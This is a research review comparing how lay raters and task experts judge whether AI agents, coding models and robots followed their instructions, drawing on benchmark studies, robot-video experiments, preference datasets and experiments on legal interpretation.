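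Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the 8 rejections, because experts made both sets of judgments and both sets were about outcome. The re-checker was applying Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, which set a different standard, so a success can become a failure without any dispute about what happened. For example, an extra purchase, which Lù and colleagues would record separately, is enough to fail the run.

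But ordinary inconsistency may account for many of the rejections. If two experts with the same guidelines disagree on 10.7% of runs, equally often in each direction, the second will reject about 5% of all runs after the first has passed them. When only 27% of runs pass, that is about a fifth of the passes, or 6 out of 30. The re-checker rejected 8. With such a small sample, the true rejection rate could be from 14% to 44%. The re-checker also looked only at successes, so couldn't find runs that the new guidelines would have moved from failure to success.

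The benchmarks that Lù and colleagues used include programs that check each run against fixed rules. These programs missed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For instance, a program may look for one particular listing when another would satisfy the request just as well.

### Disagreement about the steps

Even when people know that a run failed, they often disagree about where it went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Two students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed 66.1% of the time on which part of a multi-agent team was responsible.

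Some kinds of failure are easier to recognise than others. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers with PhD-level training labelled the problems in 185 runs and chose the same set of labels for 63.2% of the runs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for loops, where an agent keeps repeating itself, but only 0.47 for the catch-all label "other".

It can be harder to judge why an agent took a step than whether it took it. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare pairs of successful runs by agents that book taxis and choose the more efficient one. From these choices, Han and colleagues estimated that an extra message to the user reduced a run's judged efficiency about twice as much as an extra tool call, such as a search for a pickup point. Annotators agreed least when the runs differed only in tool calls. An extra search might be wasted effort, or it might prevent a booking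 at the wrong entrance. Someone who builds such agents may be better at telling which, but the study did not divide its annotators into lay people and experts.

### Software judged by its maintainers

Software seems promising for comparing lay and expert verdicts. A user can run a program and see whether it works, while a *maintainer*, who decides which changes a project accepts, also has to work with the code afterwards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding test built with maintainers. The instruction was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. One model did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed the maintainer's criteria because a later edit to the function could split the warning in two.

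A user who only ran the program would have no reason to object. The maintainer's complaint is partly about style, but the instruction also covered all warnings, and most of this warning bypassed the new function. Here, reading the code helps a rater see whether the agent followed the instruction. The test also checks scope, so a change can fail for touching files it didn't need to, much as a shopping run can fail for an unrequested purchase.

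METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often maintainers disagree with automated tests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

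METR estimated how inconsistent maintainers' reviews are by including human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Even with a great deal of relevant knowledge, the maintainers accepted only 68% of these changes, though some of the projects' standards may have changed since the merges. METR couldn't measure how often two maintainers agree, because only one reviewed each change in the study.

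Maintainers who refuse to merge a change also aren't necessarily saying that the agent disobeyed. They could reject a change because it failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, and only the first of these reasons clearly concerns the instruction. METR's own staff had reviewed AI-written code in an earlier study, but those changes were far larger, typically hundreds of lines instead of about 17, so comparing the results doesn't show how maintainers and other programmers would judge the same work.

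*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers with different amounts of experience on how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written them, and 21 were more willing. The researchers found no evidence that this difference varied with experience. However, the respondents were all code reviewers, and they stated a general attitude rather than judging particular changes.

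Other software studies compare human and automated evaluators. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), two software experts independently checked an automated system's verdicts on 148 user requirements and settled their disagreements through a separate review. The system matched the final labels 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.473. *Vibe Code Bench* (Bigeard and Gu, 2026) tested whether AI-built web applications worked. Agreement between pairs of evaluators on individual steps ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%. The choice of evaluator can clearly change the result, but neither study isolates the effect of human expertise.

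No published study appears to have lay users and task experts judge the same runs of a computer-using agent. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system that could support such a study. A user submits a task, two agents attempt it at the same time, and the user can then choose between the results or declare both unacceptable, without knowing which agent produced which. The system sends a random share of these pairs to three judges instead of one. If one judge were the person who wanted the task done and another were an expert, researchers could compare their verdicts directly. So far, Kovuru and Jannu have published the design with simulated and illustrative numbers, but no human judgments.

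## Robots that act on spoken or written commands

Lay raters are generally good at judging whether a robot followed a simple command, because they can usually see the result. If a user tells a robot arm to put a water bottle in the trash, a rater can watch a short video and see where the bottle ended up. The rater needs no training in robotics and doesn't have to compare a final message with dozens of screenshots.

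Robots are still hard to judge, partly because commands often contain words such as "near" or "next to", which have no exact limit. From one camera angle, a cup on the edge of a shelf can look safely placed, and the gripper may hide the object it is holding. Video also doesn't record force, so Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) look instead for unintended shifts in the position of a held object when scoring robot runs with their *BOT-Scale* method. A robot can also do the wrong thing so smoothly that raters don't notice or don't mind.

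### The wrong object, handled well

The robot study by Violette and colleagues, from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, shows how well lay raters can do and where they make mistakes. They recruited 326 people online and showed each of them one of 11 videos. In some videos, the robot completed its task of putting a disposable plastic water bottle in the trash. In others, it failed in one of five ways, or failed and then succeeded. Participants answered yes or no to whether the robot had done the task.

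Of the 326 participants, 307 (94%) gave the same answer as the experimenters. The robot succeeded in the videos that 181 of the participants saw, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.88.

About 11 of the study's 19 disagreements came from one video, in which the robot threw away a reusable thermos with a handle and left the plastic bottle on the table. Of the people who saw this video, 42% called it a success. Because only about 26 people saw it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 61%. Among everyone else, agreement was about 97%.

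These viewers may have mistaken the thermos for the bottle, or they may have noticed the difference and thought the thermos was close enough. Violette and colleagues asked only the people who answered "no" to describe what had gone wrong. They also asked everyone whether the robot had done something other than move the bottle. Those answers could help separate the two explanations, because only people who noticed the swap had a reason to say it had.

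The 94% measures agreement with the experimenters' intentions, not with experts who watched the same videos. A roboticist who hadn't staged the scene might also have mistaken the thermos for the bottle.

The payment scheme may have raised agreement too. Participants started with $10, and before each video they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. If they bet on the robot and the experimenters counted the run as a failure, they lost the $2. Violette and colleagues acknowledge that this gave participants a reason to think about what the experimenters would call a success. They consider the effect small because only 6% of participants disagreed with the official label. That argument is partly circular, since people who were guessing the official label would also agree with it. However, the yes-or-no answers earned no money, and participants judged the first video before they learned how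 the experimenters had labelled it.

The bets also show how forgiving people are of a smooth mistake. Violette and colleagues combined each bet with the participant's stated confidence to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). They then compared the scores before and after the first video:

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
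| Moved towards the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put the thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

All five runs failed to get the bottle into the trash. But people lost far more confidence in a robot that fumbled with the bottle than in one that neatly threw away a stapler instead. One participant who saw the stapler video believed in the robot's abilities but doubted that it would pick up the right item. Violette and colleagues suggest that viewers may give partial credit for the "place" half of a pick-and-place task.

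The statistical evidence for differences among the five failures is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). If the pattern is real, it matters for preference labels, because a rater choosing the better of two failed runs may well pick a robot that moved competently over one that tried to do what it was told.

Participants agreed with the experimenters less often about how the robot failed. When asked whether it had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle", 29% gave an answer that didn't match the failure the experimenters had staged. Many said yes when the robot had frozen or picked up the wrong object. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the wording. The experimenters meant the question to identify a mechanical slip, but a robot that never touches the bottle could also be said to have difficulty moving it.

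### How near is "near"?

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an older study, used less precise commands. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, typed an instruction or a question, and a second player, the solver, had to carry it out or answer it. The solver could be a person or an AI agent. Contractors from Google's internal labelling service then watched recordings and marked each as a success or a failure.

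When both players were human, individual raters matched the majority label 87.6% of the time for one role and 91.9% for the other. The paper's main text gives the lower figure for solvers, while its appendix gives it for setters. The appendix also has figures for the agents. Its results for solvers are as follows:

| Solver | Runs judged successful | Raters matching the majority | Same, with successes and failures weighted equally |
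|---|---|---|---|
| Human | over 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Best agent | 57% | 88% | 86% |
| Agent without vision | 2% | 98% | 84% |

Raters agreed most about the agent that couldn't see. It almost always failed, so someone who marked every run as a failure without watching would have matched the majority about 98% of the time. The last column corrects for most of this effect, and agreement there is much more similar across the three solvers.

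These figures also overstate how often two raters agreed, because each rater's own vote helped to form the majority. If three people had judged every recording, 87.6% agreement with the majority would mean that pairs of raters agreed about 75% of the time, and 91.9% would mean about 84%. The raters all came from one pool, so the study measures their consistency and can't compare lay raters with experts.

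The DeepMind group gives two reasons for disagreement. Some instructions are ambiguous, since people differ on how close an object must be to count as "near" another. Raters can also misread an instruction or stop paying attention. The group didn't try to separate the two causes. Clearer definitions would help with ambiguity, and more raters or better checks would help with rater error.

A separate test suggests that ambiguity was a problem. The researchers wrote programs to check a few simple tasks, and had people attempt them without being told whether they had succeeded. For "put the X near the Y", the program required the two objects to be within one metre of each other. People passed only 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they had to lift an object. Some of the failures may have been clumsiness, but the researchers concluded that people's idea of success didn't always match the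 programmed one. A strict rule makes verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily right. If someone left a ball 1.1 metres from the bed, the program would fail them even if the person who asked was satisfied.

In another recording, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fitted the words, though the setter presumably meant the aeroplane. Training in robotics wouldn't help a rater who sees only the solver's view, because the rater still wouldn't know which object the setter meant.

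### Success and quality are different judgments

A robot that drops a cup twice before putting it where the user wanted has complied, but clumsily. The DeepMind group originally let raters draw a curve of how well the player was doing over time, but switched to a simple success label because the curves took too long to draw and raters struggled to be consistent.

More recent studies that used graded scores have found higher agreement between raters. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators, whom they call experts, score robot runs from 1 to 10 using a written rubric that covered task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The intraclass correlation was 0.88 for a single annotator and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

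Those figures don't measure how reliably people recognise success, because Liu and colleagues told the annotators whether each run had succeeded. That information could also have raised agreement on quality, since everyone would mark down the same failures. The effect was probably modest, because the success label had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the experts' average score, so it explains roughly 28% of the variation. Removing that share from the real differences between runs, while keeping the annotators' errors the same, would lower the single-rater figure from 0.88 to about 0.84.

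Xue and colleagues collected eight quality ratings for each of 800 runs. The intraclass correlation for the eight-rater average was 0.951, which looks better than Liu and colleagues' 0.88 but describes a whole panel. The equivalent for one rater is about

$$\frac{0.951}{8 - 7 \times 0.951} \approx 0.71$$

Xue and colleagues calculated reliability separately for each task and then averaged the results. Differences between tasks can make raters look more consistent, and this method excludes them, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that their raters were worse.

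| Judgment | Raters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one simple task (Violette and colleagues) | 326 online participants, compared with the experimenters' label | 94% raw agreement, kappa about 0.88 |
| Quality from 1 to 10 (Liu and colleagues) | Ten experts, compared with one another | 0.88 for one rater, 0.99 for the average |
| Quality (Xue and colleagues) | Eight raters per run, compared with one another | About 0.71 for one rater, 0.95 for the average |

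The two values of 0.88 match by coincidence. One measures lay people's agreement with a known answer to an easy question, and the other measures experts' agreement with each other on a ten-point scale.

Expertise may matter more for judging quality than for judging success, since a roboticist may notice a jerky joint or a risky grasp that others miss. Liu and colleagues compared experts' scores with a formula based on completion, smoothness, collisions and time. The rank correlation was 0.78 when the researchers chose the formula's weights by hand and 0.90 when they fitted the weights to experts' rankings of other runs. The latter was about the same as one expert's correlation with the rest of the panel (0.91). The experts' judgments therefore depended largely on things anyone could measure, but the experts had shared views about how much each one mattered. Lay raters might weigh them differently,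 for instance by caring more about whether the robot finished and less about how smoothly it moved. Testing this would require lay scores for the same runs.

Quality is also harder to judge among successful runs. Xue and colleagues' automatic scorer correlated with human ratings at 0.79 over all runs, but only 0.59 over successful ones. Some drop is normal when the runs are more alike. In one successful run, the scorer recorded a positioning fault and a handling fault, while three general-purpose AI models, including a version of GPT-6.1, rated the run perfect.

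### Does it matter who teaches the robot?

If lay raters and experts judged robots very differently, robots trained on their feedback might also perform differently. Two related studies tested feedback from non-experts. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method called HuGE. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduced GEAR, which extends HuGE to robots that practise without anyone returning them to the starting position.

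In both methods, a rater sees two situations the robot has been in and picks the one closer to the goal. A model learns from these choices to estimate how far any situation is from the goal. The robot then tends to return to situations that seem close and explores from there. It learns how to move from its own attempts by treating each place it reached as if that had been the target.

Balsells and colleagues compared four sources of feedback on a simulated task, in which the robot had to find its way between rooms:

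| Source of feedback | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance with no knowledge of either field | 1 | 327 |
| An expert who knew the project and its algorithm well | 1 | 341 |

The robot learned the task both with feedback from experts and with feedback from non-experts, and Balsells and colleagues concluded that non-expert feedback did not make it perform worse. They report learning curves but not final success rates, so a small difference is hard to rule out.

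The comparison between the two individuals is weak evidence about the effect of expertise. With one person on each side, any difference could come from how careful each was, and a lack of difference could be luck. The larger groups are more informative, but they gave different numbers of labels. The Mechanical Turk workers were also selected for reliability. They held the site's "Masters" qualification for reliable workers, and the researchers excluded 12 of the original 78 for failing a set of control questions or not meeting other requirements.

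Torne and colleagues used a harder simulated task, in which a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They collected 2,678 labels from 109 non-experts in 13 countries. The robot learned faster from these labels than from ones generated by a simple formula. It also did better than it did with 1,670 labels from four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of raters does no harm. But the larger group also supplied 60% more labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

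Torne and colleagues recruited these "non-experts" from their collaborators' acquaintances, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. No expert group labelled the task for comparison.

Non-experts can also help train physical robots. Balsells and colleagues started two robots with about ten human demonstrations each. Over eight hours, 40 Mechanical Turk workers provided 453 labels for a wheeled robot, which learned to cross a furnished room. In one hour, 22 workers provided 200 labels for a robot arm, which learned to push a bowl. Balsells and colleagues didn't repeat these experiments with expert feedback.

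Even if robots trained by the two groups performed identically, that would be weak evidence that the groups agree, because both methods are designed to tolerate mistakes. A wrong label sends the robot to explore in an unhelpful place, which slows learning but doesn't change the robot's goal. When Torne and colleagues added errors to the labels, the robot took longer to learn but still succeeded. Lay raters could therefore make many more mistakes than experts and still produce an equally good robot. A method that uses the raters' choices directly as the robot's reward has less protection against such mistakes, especially if some raters are less reliable than others.

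The question was also easy. Most people can see which of two positions is closer to a doorway, or whether a microwave is open. Raters didn't have to interpret a command or decide whether the robot had obeyed it, so these labels aren't compliance judgments. Torne and colleagues had no program that could measure success on one physical task, drawing the letter U, so they asked two people to score the drawings from 0 to 10. That is closer to a judgment raters might differ on.

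### In the laboratory and on video

Robotics researchers and online workers both help rank the programs that control robots, but under very different conditions. In *RoboArena* (2025), researchers at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks, run two programs on their own robots without knowing which is which, and record which did better. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), online workers compare videos of robots in simulated scenes, which software builds from footage of real scenes.

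The two projects' raters judge different runs, so we can't tell from their rankings whether roboticists and lay people agree. Besides expertise, the raters also differ in the information they have. A researcher in the room can look at the shelf from another side and hear the gripper hit it. The researcher also knows what "near" was supposed to mean, having chosen the task. An online worker has only the recording and the words of the command.

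A fairer comparison would show films of the laboratory runs to both online workers and roboticists who weren't there, and ask each group to judge them. If these roboticists agreed with the online workers rather than with the researchers in the room, the disagreement would have more to do with being present, or with having set the task, than with knowing about robots.

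## Why lay and expert verdicts part

A roboticist in the laboratory and an online worker watching a video of the same run can disagree for several reasons. A better view will help if the worker missed something, but not if the worker saw everything and cares about different things. Few studies have tested these causes with lay raters and task experts judging whether an agent followed its instruction, so most of the evidence comes from work on preference labels, emotional support and law.

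The most detailed list of causes is the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues. They drew disagreements at random from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, read the prompts and answers, and sorted whatever seemed to have divided the raters into ten causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Does "pretend" to be a database server mean describing one or acting as one? | 20% | 22% |
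| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety refusals | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Capability refusals | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
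| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than mistakes. That may be right, but they coded only pairs of answers on which raters disagreed. Many pairs on which raters agree also differ in length, so a difference in length may not be the cause of a disagreement. Coding a sample of agreed pairs in the same way would show how much more common each difference is when raters disagree. The coders also found the work hard, and their agreement on the set of causes had a kappa of just under 0.6.

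The taxonomy does not separate experts from other annotators, so it shows why any two raters might disagree. We need other evidence to tell which of those reasons explain disagreements between lay people and experts.

### Errors only an expert can recognise

Lay raters can't object to a false statement that they have no reason to doubt. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge a system's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer mentioned one round of testing, in which 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. The scientist found this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, and also marked an error in the order of events. The system's developer, an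 NLP specialist, noted only that the answer lacked detail and crucial information.

The developer could tell that something was missing but did not know that the chronology was wrong. This is one example, chosen by the researchers, and it compares two kinds of expert. Still, a lay rater would presumably have noticed no more than the developer did.

If lay raters disagree with experts because they lack knowledge, supplying it should remove the disagreement. A researcher could tell some lay raters when the first test took place and ask for their verdict again. Others would get a true but irrelevant fact, to show how many people change their verdict just because they were given a hint. Lay raters who learn the relevant fact and still pass the answer probably have a different standard from the expert's.

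### Evidence that raters overlook

Raters can also miss errors that they would recognise if they looked at them. This probably explains some of the InFoBench crowd's mistakes on hard criteria, many of which required only counting. It probably also explains some of the verdicts that annotators changed after reading a verifier's reasoning.

Experts also miss errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compiled a list of 20 error patterns and gave it to ten more scientists, who also judged answers about their own papers. Before using the list, these scientists noticed problems with correctness and completeness. The list then appeared to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had missed. They might have found some of these on a second reading without the list.

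A researcher can find out whether a rater missed the evidence or didn't understand it by pointing to it without explaining it, for instance by asking the rater to look again at the twelfth screenshot. Raters who then change their verdict had overlooked something, while those who change it only after an explanation lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw. Asking about the facts before the verdict also helps. Viewers of the thermos video, for example, could have named the object in the robot's gripper before they judged the run.

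### Instructions with several valid readings

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a common database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. A rater who thinks of only one reading of the request will think the other answer did not do what was asked. Someone who works with databases might be more likely to expect the command prompt, though nobody has tested this.

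In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such cases are common. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers were acceptable to a majority.

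The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The 79% could therefore mean only that participants were easy to satisfy. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some describe coherent local or cultural grounds for accepting an answer that didn't come first.

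A researcher could test whether an ambiguous instruction causes the disagreement by having raters write down what it asks for before they see any output. If raters with the same reading agree in their verdicts and raters with different readings don't, the ambiguity explains the disagreement. A stronger test would randomly give each rater one of two clarified versions of the instruction, such as "reply only as the server's command prompt would". If lay raters and experts still disagree when given the same version, that disagreement must have another cause.

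### Literal wording against purpose

Raters may agree on what an instruction says and what the user wanted, but disagree about which the agent should have followed. The restaurant booking made on OpenTable instead of Resy is an example. The best evidence on how people decide such cases comes from experiments on human rules.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had annoyed customers. The volunteers decided whether various visitors had broken the rule. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly each visitor had brought a dog and how clearly it had bothered other customers.

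| What the visitor brought | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? | Share who said the visitor broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog in a purse, easily mistaken for a toy | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Taxidermied dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |

The wording generally mattered more than the purpose. Most people thought that the quiet dog broke the rule, although it bothered hardly anyone, and that the robot dog didn't, although it was a nuisance. But the quiet dog and the guide dog had almost the same ratings and very different verdicts, which neither the wording nor the stated purpose can explain. Perhaps the volunteers excused someone who needed the dog and had less sympathy for someone with a pet in a purse. In later experiments by Struchiner and colleagues, a person's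 blameworthiness affected verdicts when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, but not when they favoured analysis.

Legal training seems to make people apply rules more literally. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, 2022) found in a survey experiment across 15 countries that people tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit. Legal experts did so more than lay people because they were more inclined to set aside their moral view of the act.

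If task experts judge agents the way lawyers judge rules, they will be harder on the OpenTable booking than lay raters are. But there are good reasons to doubt that they would. Lawyers are trained to apply rules, unlike doctors or programmers, and people who like literal readings may be more likely to become lawyers. Also, a ban protects other customers, whereas a user can usually waive part of their own instruction to an agent.

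Raters' working conditions may affect their verdicts as much as their training does. When Hannikainen and colleagues rewarded pairs of players for coordinating their answers without communicating, the players kept more closely to the literal meaning. If labelling companies retain raters for agreeing with others, that could have the same effect. Experts who have plenty of time and must justify their verdicts might also be more literal than hurried crowdworkers because of those conditions rather than their expertise.

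Even raters who care only about the wording won't always agree on what it means. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers to interpret the disputed words in 180 court cases. Only about three-quarters of participants tended to agree on the meaning in a given case.

A good test would include runs where the agent departs from the wording but serves the purpose, as with the OpenTable booking, and runs where it follows the wording but defeats the purpose, as with a list of beginner's vocabulary for someone who already reads economics in Spanish. Raters who read instructions more literally will fail more of the first kind and pass more of the second, while raters who are simply stricter will fail more of both.

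### Style, detail and where to set the bar

Lay raters and experts can notice the same features of an answer but weigh them differently. In Zhang and colleagues' table, verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Complexity is a less common cause, but disagreements about it may depend more on expertise. In their example, a user has overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wants to know what it means. A physicist could find a technical explanation clear and not notice that this user wouldn't.

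A researcher could test whether lay raters and experts give different weight to length by making an answer twice as long without changing its content, then comparing how much each group's preference changes. The researcher could do the same with headings or technical terms.

Two studies of emotional support compare lay people and experts directly. They are only indirect evidence about compliance, because neither measured whether a chatbot had followed an instruction, but they show another way the groups can differ. Kumar and colleagues drew their conversations from four datasets. Their three experts, who also co-wrote the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them.

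In one conversation, the person offering support replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead, while no two experts ever split that way. The comparison is slightly unfair because some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, and so more chances of a stray rating.

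Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions while experts judged the words, though they say the crowdworkers may also have made less effort. Brief training doesn't seem to close the gap. Crowdworkers for one dataset had up to an hour of training, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.51 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts.

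In the study by Chi and colleagues, each lay rater read one post and three chatbot answers to it, and judged them with a simplified version of the experts' rubric. When both experts agreed that a behaviour was present or absent, the lay majority agreed with them this often:

| Behaviour | Present, according to both experts | Absent, according to both experts |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing the user | 86% | 59% |
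| Reframing the situation | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters could distinguish presence from absence about equally well for all three behaviours, but they were less ready to say that endorsement was present. Raters who say "yes" more readily find more true cases but also raise more false alarms, so the lower figure for endorsement in the first column doesn't by itself show the blind spot that Chi and colleagues claim. A simple correction is to add the two percentages and subtract 100, which gives 0 for random answers and 100 for perfect ones. The results are 45 for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsement.

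That is a difference in how strict raters are, and showing them borderline examples might correct it. The 60% estimate for endorsement is rough, however, because it comes from only 30 instances. Collecting graded scores would be a clearer test. If lay raters and experts rank the answers in the same order but score them at different levels, they differ in strictness. If the rankings differ too, they are probably using different criteria.

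### Answers without a settled view

When a rater has no opinion but must still choose something on the form, survey researchers call the answer a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both in two datasets used in RLHF research.

In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, one rater gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had greeted the user and offered help. Another rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive, so the rater may have had real but conflicting reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by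 at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based on their own judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a view about.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Raters scored pairs of requests with equivalent meanings more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

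Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. The scale could produce part of this pattern, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

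Raters often contradict their own earlier answers. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If two raters have exactly the same tendencies, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. A lay rater and an expert could therefore differ on a quarter of verdicts without any stable difference of opinion.

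To test whether a rater has a settled view, a researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, or reverse the order of the answers. A rater with a settled view should give much the same verdict each time. A "no view" option would also help, since survey answers change a lot when people can say they don't know. These checks can't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researcher meant "practical". To find such differences, the researcher has to ask raters what they think the question means.

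Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare lay raters with experts. A study with both groups could easily include repeated items, which would show whether experts have more settled views or only more confidence.

### How far experts differ among themselves

Experts disagree with each other for many of the same reasons as lay raters. In Kumar and colleagues' study, kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, depending on the question. The experts agreed well on things visible in the text, such as whether a reply gave practical advice, and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings.

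Experts can also disagree with themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts in NLP and information technology who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, up somewhat more often than down. A one-point change may not mean much, and the reported percentages could come from as few as eight scores.

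Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, imitate each expert. They gave it examples of the expert's scores and information about the expert's background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. The criteria made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Perhaps the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may have been rationalisations. But the model may just have been bad at applying written criteria.

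The model matched the experts more often on technical validity (36%) than on innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues think this is because innovativeness depends on knowledge from outside the proposal and on the expert's values. If they are right, experts will probably disagree most on the questions where a written rubric is least able to replace them.

### Whose verdict should stand

On matters of fact, the expert should normally prevail, because a user's satisfaction doesn't make a wrong list of side effects correct. But experts' verdicts rarely contain only facts. One of Kumar and colleagues' datasets included ratings from the people who had received the support, on questions such as whether they felt understood. For six such questions, the crowd's median kappa with these people was 0.33, while the experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and recipients may both have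 given generous scores out of politeness, which would raise their agreement. Even so, an expert in empathy has no special authority over whether someone felt understood. Expert judgment should carry the most weight where the answer doesn't depend on the user's reaction, as with a tax rule or a drug interaction.

The user who gave an instruction is the best judge of what it meant, such as whether "on Resy" was a requirement or a habit, but even they may not know until they see the result. Someone who typed "Resy" without thinking may decide that it mattered after an awkward experience with OpenTable, and the agent couldn't have followed an intention the user didn't have yet. Developers could reduce this problem by asking users beforehand which parts of an instruction are flexible, though users won't think of everything.

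Deferring to the user can also mean deferring to the expert. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports experiments in which ordinary people took the language of law to have technical legal meanings. When users ask an agent for a valid will, they presumably want one that a lawyer would call valid, even if they couldn't say what that requires.

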